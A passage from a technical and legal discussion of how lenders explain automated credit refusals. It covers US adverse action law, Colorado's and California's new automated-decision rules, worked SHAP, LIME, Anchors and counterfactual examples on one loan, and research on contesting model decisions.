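The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, it said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own technology is no defence. In a footnote, it said that lenders could use post-hoc explanations only if they could check that these approximations were accurate, which it thought might be impossible for some models.

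Circular 2023-03, of September 2023, said that a lender could not tick the nearest phrase on the checklist if that phrase did not describe the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should give details such as the type of business or the goods she bought.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty to give reasons remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. Under the Act, a statement of reasons is still adequate only if it contains the specific reasons for the refusal, with no exception for complicated models. Regulation B and its commentary still require the reasons to match the factors the lender scored. Applicants can still sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. The CFPB's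 November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, and did not include changes to the rules on notices.

With the official document gone, lenders have lost a clear warning and applicants have lost a useful argument. Its footnote on post-hoc explanations matters most here, because neither the Act nor Regulation B expressly requires a lender to test whether its vendor's reason codes are accurate. A court could infer such a requirement from the duty to give true reasons, but lenders no longer have official notice that one might.

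Supervisors are still interested in the data behind the listed reasons. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A lender that accurately gives "length of employment" as its reason may still be discriminating. The applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained a record. If her rent history came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied the report.

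### Colorado: duties for the vendor as well

Outside credit, American law has mostly not required organisations to give reasons for a refusal. An employer generally does not have to tell a rejected candidate why it turned her down. Colorado will partly change this on 1 January 2027, when the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect. The governor signed it in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law that had never come into force. Davis Wright Tremaine noted at the time, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

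The new act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though most insurers and health-care bodies follow separate rules. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the system's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The act may still apply when a human makes the final decision. The lender's 0.70 clearly qualifies, as does a ranking that determines which candidates a recruiter looks at.

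After an adverse decision, the deploying organisation has 30 days to send the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the system played in it;
- a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of her rights to correct wrong data and to ask for a human review.

The statute does not expressly require the organisation to give the principal reasons for its decision. It mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only when it requires that the human reviewer have enough information to understand them. A rejected job candidate could therefore learn that software ranked her 40th, while only the reviewer learns that a gap in her employment put her there. The reviewer must also have training, consider the primary evidence, have authority to overturn the decision and not simply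 defer to the system. The organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correct data does not cover scores or predictions.

Vendors must also tell deploying organisations what the system is for, what its known limits are, how to use and monitor it and, as far as they know, what categories of data they trained it on. They must supply the information an organisation reasonably needs for its notices as well. These disclosures give the organisation that has to answer for the model some of the vendor's understanding of it.

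The trade secret provisions further weaken the duty to give reasons. A vendor can withhold protected information if it tells the deploying organisation that it has done so. The organisation owes the consumer details of the system and its data only to the extent that the vendor supplied them. It can also withhold trade secrets itself if it tells the consumer. A notice could therefore be lawful even if it mainly states that information has been withheld. The vendor's duty to supply necessary information refers to the notices and not to the human review. The vendor must give instructions for the review where applicable, but the act does not clearly oblige it to provide the principal factors in each case.

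A lender that already sends a federal adverse action notice need not send a second letter if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The lender would probably add a short statement about the model and the applicant's rights.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before he acts. This does not apply if the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needed 0.4 of a full-time post. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the courts must then divide fault between the vendor and the deploying organisation. A contract clause that makes one of them cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts is void, unless the organisation used the system in a way the vendor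 did not intend.

### The rules under the Colorado act

The act left much of the detail to the attorney general, whose office proposed rules in August 2026. The law firm Ogletree Deakins read the proposal as requiring employers to explain how AI influenced an adverse decision and to give detailed information about data sources, which is more than the act itself requires.

The proposal also offered two tests for material influence. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), each listed circumstances in which the office would presume that a system had influenced the decision. A company could rebut the presumption by showing independent human judgement, and the tests differed mainly in how hard this would be. One factor was whether the decision-maker had authority to reach a different result based on her own analysis.

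Business groups wanted a narrower presumption and more time. An interim draft followed on 6 October with the start date unchanged, and the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this statement was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. His concern about certainty is reasonable, although companies already have 60 days to fix violations, which protects most of those that make an honest mistake.

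The office has since adopted its rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so a lender has to consider automated decisions about existing borrowers as well as new applicants. The rules also specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

### California

California's regulations on automated decisions, made under the California Consumer Privacy Act, have the same compliance date as Colorado's law, 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds vastly different. California's regulations cover only businesses subject to the privacy act, and only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. An employer whose recruiter properly reviews each ranking may therefore owe a candidate a notice in Colorado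 but nothing in California.

When the Californian regulations apply, they come closer to European law. A person can ask for enough information about the system's logic to understand how it processed her data to produce its output, and can ask how the business used that output. She can also opt out of some automated decisions. But the privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs. This includes most of the data a lender holds about its applicants, so a refused borrower would still depend mainly on her federal notice.

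### American reasons and European logic

The federal credit rules require less explanation than European law does, but they are easier for applicants to use. The lender sends two to four reasons, or an offer to provide them, without waiting for a complaint, even when a human made the decision. A European applicant usually has to ask, and may first have to show that a score was decisive. If she succeeds, she is entitled to an account of the procedure actually applied to her data, which should tell her more than a reason such as "excessive obligations". Neither set of rules reliably gives her the figure she would need to get the loan.

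The two systems differ more sharply on who must be able to explain a refusal. In the SCHUFA case, the European judges accepted that a bank generally cannot explain a bureau's score, and they required the bureau to explain it. American law requires the lender to give the reasons for the refusal and to tell the applicant that the bureau cannot give them. This puts the duty on the company the applicant dealt with, which also knows its own score threshold and lending rules.

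An American lender can meet its duty to explain a refusal with reason codes bought from another company. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the reasons to be true, but it normally places no duty on a company that only supplies a model. If the codes are wrong, the lender is liable, even though it may have had no way to check them.

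## How the standard methods explain a decision, worked on one loan refusal

Suppose the vendor's model uses only three features, and all three count against the refused applicant: her low income (I), her high debt (D) and a missed payment on her file (M). The model gives her a repayment probability of 0.70, and the lender requires 0.80.

Anyone who can run the model can investigate the 0.70 by scoring altered applications. Take a reference applicant with a good income, low debt and no missed payment, and replace some of those features with hers:

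| Features set to the applicant's values | Repayment probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Approve |
| I | 0.88 | Approve |
| D | 0.84 | Approve |
| M | 0.86 | Approve |
| I and D | 0.78 | Refuse |
| I and M | 0.84 | Approve |
| D and M | 0.76 | Refuse |
| I, D and M | 0.70 | Refuse |

High debt lowers the probability by 0.06 when it is the only problem, but by 0.14 when the applicant also has a low income and a missed payment. So there is no single answer to how much her debt lowered the probability, and each explanation method deals with this differently.

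SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactual search dominate the literature. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reviews 30 recent surveys that together cover more than 100 explanation algorithms. About 91% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than ten surveys, but SHAP, LIME, Anchors and DiCE, a counterfactual search program, each appeared in at least ten. These counts show what researchers write about, which may differ from what lenders and vendors use.

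### SHAP: dividing up the shortfall

The applicant's 0.70 is 0.20 below the reference applicant's 0.90. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides this shortfall among the three features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the method from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

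Imagine turning the reference applicant into the real one by changing one feature at a time, and recording how far the probability falls at each step. The falls depend on the order of the changes, so SHAP averages over all six orders:

| Order of changes | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, M | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| I, M, D | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| D, I, M | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
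| D, M, I | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| M, I, D | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| M, D, I | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| **Average** | **−0.04** | **−0.10** | **−0.06** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to −0.20. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is how many features it contains. The model's output is v(S) when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the output when i has her value too. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), and Σ means adding up over every possible S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For debt, the sets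 are none, I, M, and I with M:

φ_D = ⅓(0.84 − 0.90) + ⅙(0.78 − 0.88) + ⅙(0.76 − 0.86) + ⅓(0.70 − 0.84) = −0.10

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues derived the same weights for refused loans at the American bank Wells Fargo. They prefer to divide the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because developers usually build credit models on that scale. Using log-odds hardly changes the proportions in this example.

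Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the score, a feature missing from the input gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to give that feature more effect. This uniqueness holds only once the values of v are fixed. The proof does not determine which reference applicant to use, and a different one would produce different values.

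An exact calculation runs the model on every combination of features. With three features, that takes 8 runs, and with 20 it takes more than a million. Software for models with many features therefore runs only a sample of the combinations, and the results are estimates.

Mixing the features of two people can also produce an applicant who could not exist. Lundberg and Lee defined the output without a feature as the model's average output over people who share the features already set. That is hard to compute, so they suggested treating the features as independent and filling the gaps from any reference applicants. Their Kernel SHAP does this by default. *RelShap* (2026) describes that default form as the most widely deployed and warns that its mixtures may not resemble real data. For example, it could combine a credit limit of 10,000 and a balance of 2,000 with a record of having used 90%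 of the limit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this by replacing all three items together. However, this gives a single share for "revolving credit", which does not show whether a refusal letter should mention the balance, the limit or the percentage.

### Changing the reference applicant

We can also compare her with someone who has a good income and no missed payment but already has high debt. The model gives this reference applicant 0.84, so the lender would approve that application too.

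The shortfall is now 0.14. Debt contributes nothing to it, because both people have high debt. Low income reduces the probability by 0.06 whether it is added before the missed payment (0.84 to 0.78) or after it (0.76 to 0.70). The missed payment reduces it by 0.08 in either order.

| Reference applicants | Their average score | Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
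| Low debt | 0.90 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| High debt | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Half of each | 0.87 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

Debt was the main reason for the refusal and is now missing from the list, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A letter based on the high-debt reference would mention her missed payment and her income but not her debt, even though lower debt is the only single change that would get her the loan.

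Both lists are correct answers to different questions. The low-debt reference shows why she scored worse than a strong applicant, and the high-debt reference shows why she scored worse than an approved applicant with similar debts. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore argues that the person receiving the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, although in practice a refused applicant rarely gets that choice.

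Software often uses many reference applicants. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) distinguishes Baseline SHAP, which uses one fixed reference, from Background SHAP, which averages the results over a whole dataset, and describes the average as more accurate. The average depends less on one unusual person, but it still depends on who is in the dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background data changes the quantity the method estimates. In the loan example, the missed payment overtakes debt as the leading reason once more than a third of the reference applicants have high debt.

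Lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best possible values, according to Nair and colleagues, who consider something like the median more reasonable. A near-perfect reference makes every weakness look serious, though the applicant needed only 0.80 to pass. American lenders may also compare her with people at or slightly above the pass mark, and the high-debt reference, at 0.84, is closer to that mark.

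Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of this choice on simulated credit files, using five sets of 400 refused applicants. They compared each applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference group affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did.

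One of their applicants had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average but had fewer late payments, so comparing her with that group made late payments the main reason for her refusal. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so comparing her with them made her use of credit the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. The 32% comes from a simulation and may not hold for a particular lender, but any model scored this way can produce the same effect.

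### LIME: a simple formula near one applicant

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating a complicated model around one person with a simple formula. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create many altered versions of the applicant by changing features at random.
2. Run the model on each version.
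3. Give more weight to versions that resemble the applicant.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results, using no more than K features.

The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the applicant, z is an altered version of her, f is the vendor's model and dist is a measure of how different two applicants are. Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas, and here simply rules out any with more than K features. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight π(z) falls as the versions become less like her.

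The loan example has only eight possible versions, so random sampling is unnecessary. If σ is very large, all eight count equally and the coefficients are −0.04 for income, −0.10 for debt and −0.06 for the missed payment. These happen to equal the Shapley values, but the fitted formula gives the applicant 0.72 instead of 0.70. As σ shrinks, only the applicant and the three versions that differ from her in one feature still count. The coefficients then approach −0.06, −0.14 and −0.08, and the formula gives her exactly 0.70 but gives the low-debt reference applicant 0.98 instead of 0.90.

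The user has to choose between these accounts by setting σ, and also has to choose the distance measure, the number of samples and K. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, so the contributions need not add up to the score. Nair and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for explaining a refusal when the refused applicant is far from the approved one, because a formula that fits near her may fail at that distance; the 0.98 is a small example of such a failure.

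LIME can still show an analyst that something is wrong with a model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a hypothetical LIME explanation in which asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. That would suggest the model makes errors when scoring applicants similar to her, though not necessarily in the applicant's own score.

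### Anchors: a rule that is enough for a refusal

SHAP and LIME give each feature a number. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, wanted an explanation that also made clear which other people it applied to. An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the applicant and nearly always leads to the same decision, whatever her other features are. A rule A qualifies if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

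where x is the applicant, z is a randomly altered applicant and f now stands for the decision. The left-hand side is the rule's precision, meaning the share of altered applicants satisfying A who get the same decision as she did. The user sets the minimum precision τ, which was 0.95 in the original paper. The program only estimates precision from samples, so the user also sets δ, the accepted risk that the true precision is below τ. Among the rules that qualify, the best has the widest coverage, meaning that it applies to the most people.

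The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Suppose each feature outside the rule is equally likely to have the applicant's value or the low-debt reference applicant's:

- With no conditions, the lender refuses 3 of the 8 combinations.
- Low income alone leads to refusal in 2 of 4 combinations, a missed payment alone in 2 of 4 and high debt alone in 3 of 4, so the search keeps high debt.
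- Adding either low income or a missed payment to high debt leads to refusal every time.

So there are two anchors, "high debt and low income" and "high debt and a missed payment". If low incomes are more common than missed payments among the altered applicants, the income rule has wider coverage. An explanation that gives only this rule leaves out the missed payment, which also lowered her score. With τ at 0.70, the search would stop at "high debt", even though the lender would approve someone whose only problem was high debt.

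Ribeiro and colleagues also tried Anchors on data from the online lender Lending Club. In one case, a FICO score of 649 or lower was enough for the model to predict that the loan would turn out badly. For a borrower with a middling score, the rule also needed a range for the loan amount.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists several practical limits. Users have to divide continuous features such as income into bands, and the boundaries may be arbitrary. The search may find no rule if τ is too strict, and checking precision takes a lot of computing. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations to reduce the computing needed.

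### Counterfactual search: what would have changed the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. The applicant can understand this explanation without understanding the model. To produce it, the method searches for the smallest change in the input that gives the desired output.

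In the loan example, resetting one feature to the low-debt reference applicant's value gives:

| Feature reset | New probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.76 | Refuse |
| Debt | 0.84 | Approve |
| Missed payment | 0.78 | Refuse |

The shortest counterfactual is therefore "If your debt had been low, you would have got the loan." Resetting income and the missed payment together also gives 0.84, so she could be approved without reducing her debt. If the missed payment was somebody else's, correcting the file alone would not get her the loan.

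Real features have many possible values, so a program has to search for x′, the altered applicant. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + dist(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the output she needs (here 0.80) and dist measures how much she would have to change. The number λ controls how strongly the search favours reaching the target over staying close to her. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, which can lead to different counterfactuals.

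The answer depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results. Suppose the applicant would have to cut her debt by 12,000, and debt typically varies by 4,000, which gives a distance of 3. Suppose the second route requires 9,000 more income, and income typically varies by 9,000. Its distance is then 1 plus a figure for the missed payment. If most applicants have no missed payments, the typical variation is zero, and because the formula can't divide by zero, someone has to choose that figure. If they choose 1, the second route has a distance of 2 and is the closer one, even though it changes two features.

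Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. One student had an undergraduate grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With an unadjusted distance, the search reached an average prediction by raising the grade average to 8.4, which is impossible, and the exam score to 20.6. With the recommended distance, it left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

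Someone must also decide which features may change, and excluding those the applicant cannot alter can hide evidence that the model relies on them. In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. This showed that the model's predictions depended on race, which the program could not have shown if it had kept race fixed.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds that such advice assumes the suggested change corresponds to an action a person can take, and that the model stays the same. An applicant might take a second job to reduce her debt, which would also change her income. By the time she reapplies, the vendor may have updated the model. The paper extends this criticism to the reasons given in American refusal letters and warns that both kinds of explanation give decision-makers unchecked power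 over what people learn.

### What the vendor chooses and what the lender has to know

All four methods run the model on altered applicant data, often thousands of times, so a vendor that keeps the model will normally make most of the choices, either deliberately or by accepting its software's default settings.

| Method | Result for the applicant | Uses the 0.80? | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
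| SHAP | Debt −0.10, missed payment −0.06, income −0.04 | No | Reference applicants, treatment of absent features, scale |
| LIME | Debt between −0.10 and −0.14, smaller values for the others | No | Kernel width, distance measure, number of samples, K |
| Anchors | High debt with low income leads to refusal | Yes | Precision level, bands, source of the altered applicants |
| Counterfactual search | Lower debt leads to approval | Yes | Distance measure, features that may change, number of answers |

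SHAP and LIME do not use the lender's threshold when they explain the score. If the lender accepted a score of 0.75, resetting any one of the three features would get the applicant her loan, but her Shapley values would stay the same. A vendor can therefore supply SHAP values without knowing the threshold.

To interpret a list of SHAP values, the lender needs to know who the reference applicants were, what they scored, whether the values are probabilities, log-odds or points, and whether the vendor grouped any features. To interpret a counterfactual, it needs to know the threshold and which features the vendor held fixed. A ranked list of reason codes contains none of this information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to outputs such as SHAP values and counterfactuals to help people interpret them.

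The lender can check the arithmetic without the model, since 0.90 − 0.20 gives the applicant's 0.70. But 0.84 − 0.14 also gives 0.70, so this check cannot show that the vendor used an unsuitable reference. If the lender can run the model, it can reset the debt and see the probability rise to 0.84, even if the vendor's reasons omit debt.

### What a scorecard would show directly

A lender that uses a points-based scorecard, like the one in the American example, can work out the reasons for a refusal using only addition and subtraction. If the applicant had earned 35 more points for her debts, her total would have been 35 points higher, whatever her income.

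Nair and colleagues show that in any additive model, a feature's contribution is the applicant's points for that feature minus the reference applicant's. The order in which the features are changed doesn't affect the result, and the lender doesn't have to sample or fit anything. The lender still has to choose a reference applicant, and debt would still be missing from the explanation if that applicant had the same debts. But a lender with the points table can see this and repeat the subtraction with a different reference applicant.

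A scorecard deducts the same points for high debt whether or not the applicant has also missed a payment, so it could not exactly reproduce the eight probabilities in the loan example. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a conventional scorecard treats using 85% of a credit limit the same way for someone with a spotless fifteen-year record as for someone with a two-year record and recent late payments. Górski reports that financial institutions often choose simple models anyway because their staff find them easier to work with.

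## What formal and philosophical analysis says an explanation can establish

A lender with a scorecard can show an applicant exactly how her points added up to a refusal, but not whether it was right to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues try to define what would show that. They judge a decision by the lender's own aims, so that the lender cannot dismiss a successful challenge without giving up its own principles.

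### Right by the lender's own standard

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is *normatively correct* if the applicant would have defaulted. Nobody can know this in advance, so the lender sets a threshold for the probability of repayment and accepts some mistakes. A refusal is *epistemically correct* if, among people with the applicant's true features, the share who repay is no higher than the threshold. The *actual decision* uses the model's estimate of that share and the features on file, so errors in either can make it wrong.

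If the estimated 0.70 probability of repayment is exactly right, every refusal of someone with these features is epistemically correct, but the refusal is normatively incorrect for the roughly 70 in 100 who would have repaid. An applicant can therefore be right that she would have repaid even when the lender is right that its score was sound. An explanation of how the model reached 0.70 will not show whether she is one of the 70.

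Freiesleben and colleagues rank possible challenges in four levels, with the strongest at the top:

| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Facts about her that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender misjudged what her features warrant | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
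| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly for some applicant close to her | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives some applicant close to her a wrong probability | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

They deliberately leave out objections to the lender's principles, for example that 0.80 is too strict or that lenders should not use postcodes. An applicant can raise these too, but she has to persuade the lender to change its policy.

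### An error somewhere near the applicant

People usually spot a suspicious decision by comparing an explanation with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a public dataset of 1,000 German loans. The tree refused one applicant who asked for 1,344. According to the closest counterfactual, it would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. This breaks the rules that near-identical applicants should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not help.

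One of the two decisions is clearly wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which. Either the model should have approved her at 1,344, or it should also have refused her at 1,382, and only the first correction would help her.

A simple counterexample proves the general point. A single feature between 0 and 1 equals an applicant's true probability of repaying a loan, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. A faulty model's estimate is double the feature until the feature reaches 0.5, then falls in a straight line. The model gives an applicant at 0.20 a probability of 0.40 and correctly refuses her. But it wrongly approves applicants just above 0.25, because its estimates for them exceed 0.5. A counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher value would therefore be accurate, even though refusing her was correct.

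LIME does worse. For an applicant at 0.60, it fits this model perfectly and shows that a higher value lowers the estimate, which conflicts with the truth. The model does misjudge nearby probabilities, giving 0.90 at 0.55, for example, but it correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of her. Similarly, an anchor given to someone rightly approved at 0.55 can expose a wrong approval at 0.49.

All this assumes the rule of thumb is sound, which it may not be. A lender can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income sometimes comes with unstable self-employment. The tree in the German example also performed poorly. It was right about 68% of the test cases, while approving everybody would have been right about roughly 70%. A better model would produce fewer such oddities, but an error in a nearby case would still not prove an error in her own.

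These conflicts may still help an applicant get a review. Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error for a review, and a refusal that becomes an approval when the applicant asks for 38 more seems to meet that standard. But most models are wrong somewhere, so a lender that reviewed every such conflict would spend much of its time on correct refusals.

### Grounds for reversing the refusal

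The applicant's case is clearest when her data is wrong. If the missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else, deleting it raises her probability only to 0.78, and the refusal stands. If the file wrongly records a high debt, correcting the debt raises her probability to 0.84, and the lender should approve her. Either error gives her a valid complaint about her file, but only the wrong debt gives her grounds for reversing the decision.

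She could not have learned this from the SHAP values. Adding back the 0.06 for the missed payment gives 0.76, and adding back the 0.10 for debt instead gives exactly 0.80, but the model produces neither figure. Somebody has to rerun it on the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to have "what-if" access, which would let them test a limited set of inputs. This argument depends on the model being right about the corrected applicant, but a lender that disputed that would be questioning the model it relies on.

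Another ground is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that give the same person different outcomes. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that start the process, can each produce a slightly different model. Suppose the vendor trains 100 models in the same way, with about the same accuracy, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Only one answer is epistemically correct, so at least 30 models get her case wrong. In general, the chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly is at least the smaller of the two shares, if her data are correct and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

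This is a weaker reason to reverse a refusal than wrong data would be. The 30% describes the vendor's procedure for choosing a model, and if refusing her is correct, the chosen model got her case right. The disagreement does establish that the outcome depended partly on chance, which seems a good reason for a person to look at the case. The spread of the models' estimates also matters. She is a borderline applicant if they run from 0.79 to 0.81, but if they run from 0.50 to 0.95, the vendor's data contain little information about people like her.

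The applicant can also offer evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts and notes. They argue from the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

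That proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but fails for the lender's 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants each have an estimated 0.85 probability of repaying, so the lender approves them all and is wrong about 15. New evidence then splits them into 50 at 0.78 and 50 at 0.92. The lender now refuses the first 50, of whom 39 would have repaid, and approves the others, of whom 4 will default. It is wrong about 43 people instead of 15. Yet its expected profit, at 1,000 per repaid loan and a loss of 4,000 per default, rises from 25,000 to 30,000. More evidence serves the lender's aims but does not always reduce unnecessary refusals.

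An individual applicant with strong evidence still has a good argument. Her difficulty is practical, because the lender's model has no input for the new fact. She has to explain why it changes her chances enough to alter the decision, and a member of staff has to judge whether she is right.

To support challenges on these grounds, the lender or its vendor must train extra models, answer what-if queries that could reveal trade secrets, and read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation unable to support challenges perhaps should not automate the decision. A lender that only buys a score could accept new evidence, but it would need the vendor's help to train the models and answer the queries.

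### When different models give the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a further weakness of feature attributions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on that feature's own effect.

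Suppose a model uses only debt, and compare an applicant who owes 10,000 with a reference applicant who owes 2,000:

| Debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (reference) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| 9,000 | 0.8125 | 0.775 |
| 10,000 (applicant) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

SHAP gives debt a share of −0.10 under both models, because both scores fall from 0.90 to 0.80. If she pays off 1,000, her score goes up under Model A and down under Model B. Someone who sees only the −0.10 cannot tell whether the payment would raise or lower her score.

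Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the type of model is flexible enough. For any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, they can construct two models that behave in those ways and still produce the same attribution. Any test that uses only the attribution must then satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, both measured on the model where the test does worst. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. A positive share does not establish that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a share of zero does not establish that the model ignores the feature.

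The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within a range around the applicant's value and that some reference cases lie outside that range. It also assumes a type of model that can bend, as Model B does at 8,000, such as a neural network. The theorem does not apply to the loan example with three features, because each feature has only two values.

A guarantee has to hold for every model, so even an unusual one such as Model B is enough to refute it. Two results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. First, they prove that for a family of very simple curves, with one number chosen at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would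 raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME, which is not bound by the theorem, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. Eight datasets cannot establish how common the problem is among lenders.

Explanations and direct tests can still establish much despite the theorem. SHAP still divides the shortfall among the features. For a linear model, attributions correctly show which way each feature pushes the score. The gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at the applicant's exact position, is reliable for very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly. In one example, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect a model's sensitivity to small changes in ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This result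 assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

### Errors that counterfactuals miss

A counterfactual comes from running the model on a particular change, so it avoids the ambiguity in the −0.10. But a refused applicant sees only the counterfactuals somebody selects for her. Huang and Grote examine whether a counterfactual would reveal the errors she might suspect.

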